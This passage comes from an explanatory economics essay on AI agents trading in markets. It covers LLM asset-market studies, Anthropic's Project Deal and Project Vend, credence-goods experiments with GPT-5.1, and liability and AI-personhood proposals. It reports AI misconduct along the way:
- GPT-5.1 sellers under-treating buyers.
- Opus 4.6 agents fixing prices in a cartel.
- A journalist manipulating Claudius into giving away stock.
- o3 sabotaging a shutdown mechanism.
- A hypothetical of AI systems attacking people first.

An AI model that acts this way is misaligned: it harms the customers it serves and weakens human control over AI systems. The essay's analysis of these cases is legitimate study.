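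Suppose the price reaches 20. A trader who buys in the last period pays 20 for an asset that will bring him 14.7 on average, when the same cash would have grown to 21. Buying at 20 earlier makes sense only if he expects to sell at a price that makes up for the lost interest. When enough traders expect this, the price can rise well above 14 and then collapse near the end. Human traders regularly produce such bubbles, even though they know all the payments in advance.

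### Twenty copies of one trader

Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Trading*, filled this market with 20 copies of the same model and ran it for 30 periods. They told each copy to maximise its own profit but did not tell it who the other traders were. Each copy wrote notes to read in later periods. The researchers tested six models, most released in 2024, and also ran 19 markets with people.

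They measured how far the price was from 14 in each period, squared the differences and averaged them. The square root of that average gives a typical error in the same units as the price.

| Traders | Average squared error | Typical error | What prices did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.54 | 0.7 | Stayed near 14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.79 | 0.9 | Stayed near 14 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.10 | 1.8 | Fell well below 14, then recovered |
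| Mistral Large | 5.69 | 2.4 | Small bubble, then a fall below 14 |
| Grok-2 | 17.33 | 4.2 | Bubble and crash |
| GPT-3.5 | 26.37 | 5.1 | Rose steadily without a crash |
| People (average price) | 429.80 | 20.7 | Large bubble |

Even the worst model priced the share much closer to its value than people did. The share was worth 14, and the average human price was typically about 21 units away from that. The two best models priced it almost perfectly, though none of the models had money at stake. Telling a model to maximise profit was apparently enough to make it calculate the share's value and act on it.

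The test suits a language model, though, because everyone in the market knows every relevant fact and can work out the right price with one line of arithmetic. Nobody has private knowledge, as Hayek's shipping agent does. When 20 copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agree on a price of 14, they have probably all done the same calculation, and a mistake in it would have made them all wrong. Henning and colleagues found less variety in strategy among the models than among people.

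They therefore ran three markets that mixed the six models, with four copies of each. Prices stayed near 14 in two of them, but the third had a clear bubble, though smaller than people usually produce. Mixing the models didn't reliably remove the errors.

These mixed markets also give some idea of whether selection would work. A trader who held his cash and shares for all 30 periods would finish with about 674 units on average. The six models' average final holdings ranged from 669 for Grok-2 to 690 for Mistral Large, a gap of about 3%. At that rate, it would take a great many periods for bad traders to lose much influence over prices.

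The models that had priced best on their own did not earn the most either. GPT-4o, which had kept prices within about one unit of 14, finished fifth, and GPT-3.5, which had priced worst, finished fourth. Three markets are too few to say much about which model trades better, but wealth did not appear to move towards the models that judged value correctly. A trader who knows that the price is too high can still earn less than one who buys during a bubble and sells before the price falls.

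### Bubbles among newer models

Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, ran the market with fourteen newer models and found that the agents made some familiar human mistakes. One was the disposition effect, the tendency to sell shares that have gained value and keep those that have lost it. If two agents each hold a share now priced at 16, and one paid 12 for it and the other 20, the first is more likely to sell, even though what they paid doesn't affect what the share will earn.

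Economists often explain this pattern in people by a reluctance to accept a loss. The agents showed the same pattern even though they had no savings to lose. Ouyang and Sui suggest that models pick up such habits from the human writing they are trained on. If so, a model can act like someone who minds losing money, and repeat the mistakes that come with that, while having nothing at stake.

The agents also expected recent price changes to continue. When the price had gone from 14 to 16, they tended to forecast a further rise. They followed their forecasts more closely when trading than human investors usually do. A few purchases could therefore raise the price, which could lead to higher forecasts and more purchases. During bubbles, some agents wrote in their notes that they were buying because the price was rising and that they planned to ride the bubble.

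Cash limits also weakened correction, because agents could neither borrow money nor sell shares they didn't own. A lone agent that thought a price of 20 was too high could sell its four shares, but then it could do nothing more. These limits restrain reckless buyers, but they also keep a well-informed seller from pushing the price back down.

In Ouyang and Sui's study, prompts that told models to suppress particular biases made the bubbles significantly smaller, and prompts that encouraged those biases made them larger. Models also responded to instructions in Zhou and Ackerman's writing competition, where urging a model to do well improved its work but offering it a preferred outcome didn't. An owner who knows which mistake to warn against may therefore find it easier to get careful choices by instructing a model than by giving it a stake.

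The two market studies disagree less than their summaries suggest. Henning and colleagues stress that models priced the share far better than people did, but they also saw bubbles in the Grok-2, GPT-3.5 and Mistral markets and in one of the mixed markets. A price that climbs from 14 to 18 and falls back is a bubble by any ordinary definition, but it looks almost rational compared with human prices, which were typically off by 21. Ouyang and Sui mainly asked whether the patterns known from human markets appear at all, and small bubbles can show those patterns as well as large ones.

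Differences in design might also matter. Ouyang and Sui ran 20 periods after three practice rounds, and had each agent write down what it had learned from the practice. An agent that has just written about price movements may pay more attention to them. The models were different too. Finding out which difference mattered most would require running the same models through both versions, but the prompts are an obvious place to look because a few sentences can enlarge or shrink a bubble. The newer models' mistakes are some evidence that better arithmetic alone won't eliminate bubbles.

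### Forecasts with little to lose

Agents in both studies also forecast prices before each round of trading. In Ouyang and Sui's market, an agent earned five units of cash for every forecast within 2.5 units of the actual price. A bad forecast cost it only the bonus, so the forecasting task resembles the football contest in which people competed for points and couldn't lose money.

Henning and colleagues compared their models' forecasts of the next price with people's. On average, people guessed 1.54 units too low, GPT-4o 0.04 too low, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.09 too low, while GPT-3.5 guessed 2.41 units too high. The researchers conclude that every model except GPT-3.5 forecast better than people did.

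That conclusion needs some care, because an average of this kind lets errors cancel out. A forecaster who is 5 too high one day and 5 too low the next has an average error of zero. Each model was also forecasting a market made by its own copies, and a price that hardly moves from 14 is easier to predict than a human bubble. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's errors were small but not entirely random. Its error in one period often helped to predict its error in the next, so it could have made better use of its past mistakes.

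The change in forecasts over time is better evidence about correction. GPT-4o's forecasts started too high and gradually moved closer to the actual price. Its weights didn't change and it faced no penalty for errors; it used only the published prices and its own notes. GPT-3.5 had the same kind of information for 30 periods, but its forecasts drifted further above the actual price.

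## Trials in which AI agents choose for people who are not present

Nobody owned the traders in those simulated markets, so nobody could look at GPT-3.5's forecasts and replace it. When an agent shops for a person, she loses the money if it pays too much, and she can change its instructions, pick another model or go back to shopping for herself. Her loss could then lead her to correct the agent's mistakes even if the agent has nothing to lose, but only if she finds out that it paid too much.

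### Sixty-nine people and their agents

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week in December 2025 when employees at the AI company's San Francisco office traded with one another and its model, Claude, did all the bargaining. Sixty-nine employees volunteered. Claude interviewed each for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell, at what prices, and in what negotiating style, and Anthropic turned the answers into instructions for that person's agent. Each agent had $100 to spend. Afterwards Anthropic gave each person a gift card worth $100 plus whatever their agent had earned, minus whatever it had spent, so an agent's bad bargain could cost the person it represented money.

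The agents advertised goods, haggled and closed deals in a chat channel without consulting anyone. Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting an agent that used Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. People would exchange goods based on only one market, which was one of the two that used only Opus, and they didn't learn which one it was until they had completed a survey.

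In that market the agents made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. One agent, whose owner had told it to buy itself a present for under $5, chose 19 ping-pong balls.

The same goods were on sale in all four markets, so Anthropic could compare what each model got for the same item. Among the 161 items that sold at least twice, Opus earned $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are fairly large given the median price of $12. One person's broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was. In the mixed markets, people with Opus also completed about two more deals each.

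The 69 people made 186 deals, so each took part in five or six on average. At about $2.60 a deal, having the weaker model would have cost a typical participant around $14, plus whatever she would have gained from the two deals she would have missed. The $14 estimate may be a little high, because the comparison covers only completed deals. Anthropic points out that Opus may have been better at finding good opportunities as well as at haggling.

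### Whether anyone noticed

In the survey, people saw their results from all four markets and rated the fairness of individual deals from 1 (unfair to one side) to 7 (unfair to the other). The average was 4.05 for deals made by Opus and 4.06 for deals made by Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred their results with Haiku. Anthropic concluded that people with the weaker model did worse without noticing.

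That conclusion is a little too strong. Chance could easily produce a split of 17 to 11, but so could a real preference for Opus. If 70% of people preferred the stronger model's results, a test on 28 people would still fail to detect this about half the time. An average fairness rating near 4 can also result from deals that people thought unfair in opposite directions. People were ranking everything they had bought and sold, so someone might sensibly prefer the market in which she got a bike to the one in which she finished $14 richer.

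Even so, the participants had far more information than an ordinary customer would. A seller who looked carefully could see that her bike had sold for $65 in one market and $38 in another. Outside an experiment, she would see only the $38 and have no particular reason to think it was low.

A seller who suspected something was wrong might first tell her agent to bargain harder. In Project Deal this made no reliable difference. Sellers who asked for aggressive bargaining got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher, which explained nearly all of the gap. Buyers who asked for it didn't pay less. People chose their own instructions, so this isn't a clean test, and Anthropic mentions a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra in which instructions did matter. But a seller in this market who blamed her instructions would probably have changed the wrong thing, because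 the model mattered more, and she hadn't chosen it.

The participants were also volunteers who worked for the company that built the models, so they were likely to favor such a service, and 46% of them said they would pay for one. Since the real market used only Opus, nobody lost money by having Haiku, and someone who had really sold her bike for $38 might have paid closer attention. Participants also could not change or dismiss their agents partway through, so the trial provides some evidence about whether owners would notice a loss, but none about whether they would act on it.

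### A shop that kept giving discounts

In an earlier trial, the people who bore the losses could see the accounts and rebuild the agent. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports on a month in 2025 when Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, ran a small shop in the company's office. It chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while people from Andon Labs, a firm that evaluates AI safety, did the physical work. Claudius's prompt included an instruction to make a profit and a statement that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

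Claudius lost money. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it paid. It also offered Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although nearly all its customers were Anthropic employees. When one of them pointed this out, Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

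Anthropic suspects that Claude's training to be helpful led it to treat customers as a friend would. Claudius behaved as though it cared about the customer asking for a discount rather than the owner paying for it. The threat of bankruptcy in its prompt didn't change this behavior.

In the second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the owners switched to newer versions of Claude and gave Claudius better search tools, a display of what each item had cost, and a way to collect payment before placing an order. They also told it to check prices and delivery times before making a customer an offer. Money-losing weeks became rare, and the shop opened branches in New York and London.

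They also put Claudius under pressure from a second agent, Seymour Cash, which acted as chief executive and set targets such as selling 100 items in a week. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable in spite of Cash. Cash ran on the same underlying model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots, so it was poorly placed to correct Claudius's mistakes.

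According to Anthropic, the required checks were among the changes that helped most. This fits the experiments in which models responded better to instructions than to a promised reward. But the owners changed many things at once, and the customers were getting tired of asking for discounts, so the trial can't show how much each change contributed.

The owners' losses led to correction here, though Claudius's own mistakes mostly had not. The owners had weekly figures, colleagues who could explain what had gone wrong, and complete control over the agent's tools and instructions. Someone using a ready-made shopping agent may have none of these.

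The results also depended on who the customers were. Anthropic lent the shop to the *Wall Street Journal*, and Globes published a reporter's account in Hebrew as *This Is What Happened When an AI Agent Was Appointed to Run the Office Snack Machine*. The first version of Claudius followed its rules while only a handful of people could talk to it. Then the newspaper let in nearly 70 journalists, and one of them used more than 140 messages to persuade Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962. Within days Claudius had given away almost all of its stock, including a PlayStation 5, and it lost more than $1,000.

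A later model, Claude Opus 4.6, did much better in a simulation. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that in an Andon Labs test, it started with $500 and finished with just over $8,000 on average. When it competed with other agents running machines at the same location, it arranged with them to fix prices, and bottled water went up to $3. An owner who looked only at the profits would have found nothing to correct, because the customers bore the cost.

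### An election for chief executive

Project Vend included a vote, although neither project put an agent to work in a court or a public election. Anthropic let staff choose a name for the agent later called Seymour Cash. An employee called Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". Another employee claimed that their whole part of the organisation had voted for it, and Claudius accepted this without evidence. The same employee then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", and Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected chief executive. The people running the project had to intervene and give the job to the agent they had intended for it.

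The overseers could correct this easily because they were watching and already knew who was supposed to get the job. A saver whose agent votes her shares in a merger would find it harder to correct her agent. Project Deal's participants at least took home what their agents had bought, but the saver would see only a share price, which might fall for many other reasons, and her few votes would almost certainly not have decided the result. How well agents bargain over a bike is therefore weak evidence of how well they would vote.

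### Repairs that the buyer can't check

Many purchases are what economists call credence goods, meaning the buyer can't be sure what she got. A driver can tell that her car runs again, but not whether it needed the expensive repair or whether the garage did the work. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to play both the buyers and the sellers.

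Each market had four buyers and four sellers. A buyer had either a small problem or a big one, with equal probability, and only the sellers could tell which. A cheap treatment cost the seller 2 and solved only small problems. A thorough treatment cost 6 and solved both. A buyer received 10 if the seller solved her problem and nothing otherwise, and paid the price either way. A buyer who stayed out of the market received 1.6. Sellers posted a price for each treatment, but in the basic version they could give the cheap treatment and charge for the thorough one.

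A seller who posts prices of 5 and 8 earns 3 on a small problem and 2 on a big one if he is honest. If he always gives the cheap treatment and charges 8, he earns 6 every time. The buyer's problem is then solved half the time, so she pays 8 for an expected benefit of 5 and loses 3 on average. When GPT-5.1 set prices in a single round without special instructions, the prices averaged about 5 and 8, and the buyers sensibly did not buy. When a rule obliged sellers to solve the problem, every buyer bought.

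Erlei and Meub also ran 16-round markets. Sellers soon cut their prices, and from about the fourth round almost every buyer bought. So buyers put pressure on sellers only over prices. Sellers prompted to maximise their own payoff gave the cheap treatment for practically every big problem, right to the end. Sellers with no stated objective did so 87% of the time when buyers could recognise them from one round to the next, and almost always when buyers couldn't.

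These buyers knew more than the driver at the garage. The thorough treatment always worked, so a buyer who paid and got nothing could infer that the seller had cheated her, though she could not detect overcharging or unnecessary treatment. In half of the markets she also knew which seller it was, and she could always choose not to buy. Yet when sellers were self-interested and identifiable, the four buyers together made $55 over the 16 rounds, less than the $102 they would have made by never buying.

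When the same kind of seller was anonymous, the buyers made $160. The reported figures suggest that luck plays a large part in the difference, so it may not mean that recognising sellers made matters worse.

The anonymous sellers gave the cheap treatment nearly every time and charged about 3.95. If half of the problems were small, their buyers should have made only about 1 per purchase (half of 10, minus 3.95). The buyers averaged 2.50 a round, which is possible only if well over half of their problems were small. The gap between $160 and $55 is therefore weak evidence about reputation.

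People don't do very well in this market either. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter published an experiment with nearly the same rules in 2011. Human sellers under-treated 73% of big problems when they were anonymous and 64% when they weren't. Human buyers averaged 1.21 and 0.94 a round, which is also less than they would have made by staying out of the market. They paid higher prices than the GPT-5.1 buyers did. Humans as well as AI agents therefore make the mistake of continuing to buy from dishonest sellers.

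Human and AI sellers differed most clearly when they had to charge for the treatment they had given. Under-treatment by anonymous human sellers fell from 73% to 53%, but GPT-5.1 sellers with no stated objective still under-treated almost every big problem.

Under this rule, a buyer can tell from the prices whether a seller has a reason to cheat. A seller who charges 3 and 7 earns 1 from either treatment, so he has no reason to cheat, and an honest seller is worth 5 to the buyer on average. A seller who charges 3 and 5 earns 1 from the cheap treatment and loses 1 on the thorough one, so he will always give the cheap one, which is worth only 2 to the buyer. The GPT-5.1 buyers mostly chose low prices, which rewarded the sellers who had the most reason to cheat them.

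Changing the sellers' instructions worked much better. When Erlei and Meub told sellers to care only about fairness, or to maximise the joint payoff of buyer and seller, under-treatment fell to a few per cent in most markets. But a buyer can't write the seller's prompt, and in the markets without the charging rule, sellers who maximised the joint payoff lost money on average. An owner of such a seller would have good reason to change the instructions back. The experiment used one model and had no human owners, so it can't show whether a person who was losing money would have intervened.

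### Whether agents with preset goals discover anything

Some followers of Mises and Hayek think that trade between agents would fail even if the agents bargained well and the sellers were honest. Mises Wire's *When AI Agents Trade with AI Agents, Price Discovery Dies*, an essay from April 2026, argues that people often learn what something is worth to them only when they have to decide whether to pay for it. A woman who pays $12 rather than walk to another shop reveals a preference she might not have been able to describe beforehand. On this view, an agent only carries out goals it has been given, so the price two agents agree on contains only what was already implicit in their instructions. The essay compares owners who set agents' objectives to central planners who set production targets.

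Trading can reveal information that no participant had, even when their values are preset, as it did when Gode and Sunder's random traders found who should trade with whom. Similarly, in Project Deal, an Opus agent offered a lab-grown ruby for $60, and several interested buyers bid it up to $65. Neither the owner nor the agent had known that so many people would want it. The folding bike's price, however, changed from $38 to $65 because of the model, so the change reflects bargaining skill, not what the bike was worth to anyone.

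The objection is more convincing when it concerns the goals themselves. One participant in Project Deal collected his purchases and found that his agent had bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned. The agent had judged his taste very well, but it lacked a fact he would have remembered at once. Hayek wrote about this kind of local knowledge, and a ten-minute interview is a poor way to collect it.

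The essay also argues that fixed goals are easy to exploit. If a purchasing agent ranks suppliers by a formula, suppliers will learn to score well instead of supplying better goods. Human buyers eventually notice and change the formula, while agents keep using it. The GPT-5.1 buyers that kept choosing low prices fit this description. But an agent's owner can also change the formula, as Claudius's owners did. An owner who notices the problem can correct an agent that has nothing at stake, just as investors can correct the company director in Mises's example.

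The essay's real-world evidence comes from online advertising, where programs have traded ad space with one another for more than a decade. It says that fraud consumes 20–30% of spending, but also puts losses at $41.4 billion in what it calls a trillion-dollar market, which would be about 4%, so the two figures can't both be right. Fraud on either scale would be serious, but the advertisers are people who lose real money. The example may therefore show how hard it is for them to trace their losses, rather than what happens when no participant bears the losses.

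Other economists expect agents to make markets work better. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity*, start from transaction costs, which are the time and trouble of finding a seller, agreeing on terms and checking that the seller keeps to them. An agent can ask dozens of sellers for a quote with almost no time or effort. If it consistently buys better products for its owner, producers get a clearer signal about what people want and have more reason to make it.

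An agent could compare every bakery in town for the shopper who bought the stale loaf. Lower transaction costs would make it easier for her to leave a bad seller but no easier to recognise one, because the agent doesn't eat the bread. Its search helps only if she tells it that the loaf was stale, or if other customers have said so somewhere it can read.

Shahidi and colleagues concede part of the Austrian case. They expect agents in the near term to combine the wishes people have expressed, not to uncover tastes people can't put into words, though they think better agents could help uncover them. An agent for a home buyer might notice that she keeps choosing houses near parks and ask whether that matters to her. If so, whether delegation ends discovery depends partly on how often agents come back to people with questions, which Project Deal's agents never did.

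Shahidi and colleagues also warn that an agent supplied by a shopping platform may steer customers towards whatever suits the platform. The platform would then gain from the shopper's losses and would have little reason to fix the agent unless enough customers noticed and left.

### Agents that people can't read

An owner who reviews her agent's work has to understand what it did. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, Brunnermeier (2026) considers what would happen if she couldn't, a problem he calls asymmetric understanding. One side can reliably predict how the second will respond, while the second side's best picture of the first is systematically wrong.

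This differs from ordinary asymmetric information, where one side merely knows more facts. A used-car dealer may know that the brakes are worn, but the customer would understand if he told her. Brunnermeier illustrates the deeper problem with a move by AlphaGo, a program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Expert commentators knew the rules and could see the whole board, but they thought the move was a mistake and understood its value only later in the game.

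Brunnermeier argues that such agents would make prices harder to read. When a share price falls, investors try to work out what the sellers know, which requires some idea of how sellers turn information into trades. If most of the selling comes from programs whose reasoning nobody can follow, the price may contain plenty of information that people can't extract.

This would weaken Hayek's argument less than it might seem, since his tin users can respond to a price without knowing the reason for it. Someone deciding whether to open a new mine does need to know the reason, because a ten-year shortage justifies the investment and a burst of trading by programs doesn't. Brunnermeier's concern therefore applies mainly to investors and central banks, who have to infer the reasons behind a price.

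Asymmetric understanding also doesn't explain what happened in Project Deal. The agents bargained in plain English, so anyone could have followed the haggling over the bike. But its owner would normally have had no second price to compare with the first. Brunnermeier presents his paper as preparation for an extreme case, and he thinks the benefits of AI in finance probably outweigh the risks.

His argument does raise a difficulty for the Mises Wire essay's proposal to require human approval for important transactions. Brunnermeier expects people who must approve too many to stop reading and simply agree, but if they approve only a few, the agent acts unchecked the rest of the time. And someone who can't understand a trade can't judge it, so approving it makes her responsible for the result without giving her control over it.

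Approval probably helps more when the person has the information the agent lacks. The man with two snowboards would have rejected the second one immediately. But the owner of the bike might well have approved a sale at $38, because she couldn't have known from the offer that a different agent could get $65.

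## Proposals to make AI agents or their owners bear losses

Owners won't catch every mistake when they approve their agents' actions, so lawyers and economists have proposed ways to hold someone responsible for those mistakes, or at least for the ones that injure people. The law could make the agent's owner or developer pay for the damage. A court or platform could seize money that the agent holds, or the law could go further and give the agent its own rights and debts.

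### Charging the owner or the developer

Suppose a clinic's agent orders surgical gloves from a supplier that sells fakes. A patient catches an infection, and a court makes the clinic pay. The agent loses nothing, and its next order will be no better unless the clinic tells it to use approved suppliers or replaces it with an agent built on another model. If the patient could recover the money from the developer instead, the loss would fall on the only firm that can retrain the model, which would change how it orders gloves everywhere. But the developer may know nothing about this clinic's suppliers, so it would probably fix a different part of the problem.

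Charging owners for the damage their agents cause works less well if they can't pay. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), Steven Shavell explained that people take too little care to avoid losses larger than their assets, because they can lose only what they own. Suppose a firm with assets of 10,000 runs an agent that has a 10% chance each year of causing 100,000 of damage. A yearly check that halves that chance would prevent 5,000 of damage a year on average, so it is worth its price of 3,000. But the firm can't lose more than 10,000, so the check saves it only 500 on average, and it won't pay for one.

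Compulsory insurance can restore the firm's incentive to check its agent. An insurer that has to cover the full 100,000 must charge about 10,000 a year for an unchecked agent and 5,000 for a checked one, so the firm saves about 5,000 in premiums by spending 3,000 on the check. The law has to make the firm buy the policy, because without one the firm's own expected loss is only 1,000. To avoid moral hazard, the insurer must also be able to see whether the firm did the check. Otherwise it will charge the same premium either way, and the firm will have no reason to do the check.

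AI agents are harder to insure than drivers. Insurers have decades of accident records for drivers, but a developer may replace the model behind an agent within months, and the old model's record may be a poor guide to the new one. One failure could also affect thousands of customers who use the same model, so insurers would receive many claims at once.

Before anyone can be made to pay for damage, someone has to work out whose agent caused it. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which a person asks an AI assistant to speed up a slow home internet connection. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult other companies' models and an outside network-mapping service. Three months later the FBI arrives because the house has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the AI agents no longer exist, and nobody will claim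 the one that authorised the connection.

Arbel and colleagues think tracing each action to a responsible person is necessary but not enough. Owners may be abroad, dead or bankrupt. More importantly, even careful owners can't foresee everything an agent will do, and an agent would be of little use if its owner had to watch every decision. The paper compares the agent to a Wal-Mart employee who commits murder. Suing Wal-Mart may make it hire more carefully, but only the employee knew what he was planning, so the law needs to be able to punish him too.

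Liability can have some effect even when the owner couldn't practicably have prevented the harm, so the claim that it deters nothing in such cases is too strong. An owner who must pay for every accident, however careful she was, has a reason to use the agent less or keep it away from dangerous work. Shavell made this point about accidents in general in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). But using the agent less also loses some of the good it does, whereas a threat that influenced the agent itself could in principle stop only the harmful acts.

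### Money that an agent can forfeit

A Roman master could let a slave use a fund called a peculium to do business. The master legally owned the fund, but people who traded with the slave could claim against it, and the master's liability was generally limited to what it held. Ugo Pagallo discussed a "digital peculium" for robots in *The Laws of Robots* (2013). An owner would set aside a sum for the agent's business, so that people dealing with the agent would know how much they could recover and the owner would know the most she could lose. Posted collateral is similar, except that a platform holds the money and keeps it if the agent breaks the rules.

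Suppose a harmful act gains the agent 100, and the platform detects it one time in five. If the agent then forfeits an amount F, the act costs it 0.2F on average. The act stops paying only when

0.2F > 100,

so the forfeit must exceed 500. If the agent also has to hand back the 100, a forfeit above 400 is enough. An agent that holds only 300 expects to lose 60 and will go ahead. This is Shavell's problem again, though a platform can at least check the balance before it lets the agent start work.

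This calculation assumes that the agent cares about money. Suppose its instructions are simply to deliver a report by Friday, and it could finish on time by copying a confidential database. Finishing counts for 100 in terms of whatever the agent is trying to achieve, and each unit of money counts for *m*, as in the earlier model of effort. The threat works only if

0.2 × m × F > 100.

The forfeit must exceed 500 if *m* = 1 and 5,000 if *m* = 0.1. If *m* = 0, no forfeit is large enough. The experiments in which promised pay did not change models' answers give little reason to assume that *m* is high. Arbel and colleagues have built an online simulation to show sceptics that models respond to legal penalties, but in a simulation the penalty is only described to the model.

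A forfeit that deters nothing can still be useful, because it compensates the victim and leaves the agent with less to spend on the next harmful act. This limit lasts only until someone refills the account. If the owner does so every evening, the agent is like the factory whose parent company covered its losses. The owner then bears the loss and may well respond to it even if the agent doesn't. A digital peculium may therefore work mainly by motivating the person who funds it, while also limiting how much she can lose.

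A developer who can train an agent to respond to forfeits can often train it to avoid the harm directly. The threat of a forfeit is most useful against harms that nobody anticipated, because the agent might infer that an unfamiliar act will lead to a lawsuit.

### Agents with rights and debts of their own

Some agents might have no owner to refill the account. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then harms someone, the victim has nobody to sue. Shipowners who live abroad or hide behind shell companies pose a similar problem, so maritime law lets courts arrest the ship and, if the owners don't appear, sell it or its cargo to pay the claim. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a court could likewise seize an agent's operating capital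 or "arrest" its software. They see legal personality as a set of separable rights and duties, so an agent could be sued without having the right to vote, and without anyone deciding whether it is conscious.

The comparison is limited because a ship can't change its behaviour. Arresting it puts pressure on owners who want it back. If an AI agent has no owner, such pressure works only if the agent itself responds to it.

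Salib and Goldstein had already made a case for deterrence in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). In their scenario, people may shut down or retrain a capable AI system whose goals they don't share, however well it behaves, so the system has little to lose by attacking them. They argue that the two sides are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by striking first. They propose letting such systems own property, make contracts and sue for injuries, so that peaceful trade becomes worth more to both sides than conflict.

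Suppose trade brings an AI system 10 a year, and it values each year's income at nine tenths of the previous year's. All its future trade is then worth 100, and it would not give that up to gain 60 from an attack. If people could take its earnings at any time, it would have much less reason to hold back. On this argument, a right not to suffer needless harm would do little to prevent an attack, because it creates no gains from trade. The argument also requires people to keep their promises, and it fails if an attack would gain the system 150, as it might if the system could easily do without people.

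*How to Count AIs* proposes a legal form called the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which people would own and AI agents would run. A public register would record the owners' names. The A-corp could hold property, sign contracts and face lawsuits. An agent with the A-corp's main digital key could act for it and issue narrower permissions to other agents, such as permission to spend up to $100. The law would treat anything an agent did with a valid permission as the A-corp's own act, so the A-corp couldn't escape a debt by blaming one of its agents.

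Arbel and colleagues expect these agents to care about money because any goal, from discovering drugs to restocking a vending machine, requires computing power, which costs money. They argue that an agent that understands this will try not to lose assets. The argument is reasonable for an agent with a long-term goal. It is weaker for an agent with a short task, such as writing a report, because that agent may have no use for money once the task is done.

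An A-corp can also lack the money to pay for harm it causes. Its owners would normally lose only what they had invested, even if an A-corp with 300 caused 100,000 of damage. Arbel and colleagues answer that courts can already make owners pay if they put too little capital into a company, and that business partners may refuse to deal with an A-corp that couldn't cover its mistakes. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car has no chance to refuse, and Arbel and colleagues give such accidents as one reason to make registration compulsory eventually. Registration would help her find the A-corp, but the A-corp would also need enough capital or insurance to compensate her.

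### Punishing the right agent

A penalty deters a wrongdoer only if the wrongdoer minds it. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whichever of them does wrong. Punishing Anna won't influence Betty if Betty doesn't care about her. If the twins care only that one of them succeeds, Anna will give Betty her savings so that no court can take them, then willingly confess to what Betty did. The law should punish only the wrongdoer if the twins have separate aims, and both of them if they act as a unit.

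An AI agent and its copies could resemble either pair. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which o3, an OpenAI model released in 2025, sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. The model resisted less when researchers told it to allow "the machine", rather than itself, to shut down. Models that already resisted did so more when researchers told them that the computer held their only copy. Perhaps some models treat their copies as a continuation of themselves. But these tests are weak evidence about what a model would count as its own loss, because models also respond to wording changes that shouldn't matter.

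Penalties also work only if an agent's goals last, since the prospect of a fine next year may not deter an agent whose goals will have changed by then. *An Economy of AI Agents* cites recent work that questions whether language models have stable preferences, and it warns that even if a system does optimise, nobody can be sure what it is trying to optimise.

Arbel and colleagues hope to avoid both difficulties by letting the agents organise themselves. An agent that gives full control of its A-corp to another agent with different goals may see the money spent on those goals, and no court will help it recover the money, so it has good reason to share control only with agents it trusts. A-corps that misjudge this will run out of money and close, while the survivors will act as if they had steady goals, even if some of the models inside them don't. Their account relies on selection as well as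 incentives, so it needs variety among the agents and time for selection to work. If most of the agents are copies of one model, they may all trust the wrong partners.

### A new name after every fraud

Customers also rely on lasting identities, because they can avoid a dishonest agent only if they recognise it. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that can steal from its customers and return under a new name. A good reputation brings it more business, which gives it more to lose by cheating but also more to steal.

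Let f be its fee per unit of business, θ the share of that business it could steal, and β the value it puts on a unit of income one period later. If the agent posts no collateral and its reputation changes very slowly, a better reputation makes cheating more tempting when

θ > f / (1 − β).

The right-hand side is the value of all the present and future fees from one unit of business.

With a fee of 6% and β = 0.9, those fees are worth 60% of the business. If the agent can steal 70%, then on business of 100 cheating is worth 10 more than honesty, and on business of 1,000 it is worth 100 more. With β = 0.95, the fees would be worth 120%, more than the agent could possibly steal, and a better reputation would make honesty more attractive.

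Whether the agent cheats also depends on the cost of a new identity. In the case with β = 0.9, suppose a new identity brings in business of only 10. If it costs 50, the model's formula implies that cheating is profitable once the agent handles more than about 446. If it costs 20, the threshold falls to about 146. If it costs 5, the agent does best to cheat at any size and keep changing its name, since even a newcomer can steal 7 and have 2 left after paying for the next identity.

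Being able to get a new name easily therefore weakens penalties attached to a name, such as bad reviews and bans. A ban may still be worth having, because in Gatta and colleagues' numerical results, agents generally have less reason to cheat if they must start again than if they can keep their old name and part of their record.

Collateral works differently because the platform keeps it even if a cheating agent returns under a new name. If the agent in the example must post 20% of its business as collateral, cheating brings it 50% instead of 70%. If tying up this money costs 3% of the collateral each period, honesty is worth 54%, so the agent has no reason to cheat, whatever the size of its business.

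Honest agents also bear the cost of tying up money as collateral. This cost makes extra business less valuable to them, so in the model a larger collateral requirement never increases the effort they put into quality and may reduce it. Gatta and colleagues therefore advise platforms to require no more collateral than is needed to prevent cheating.

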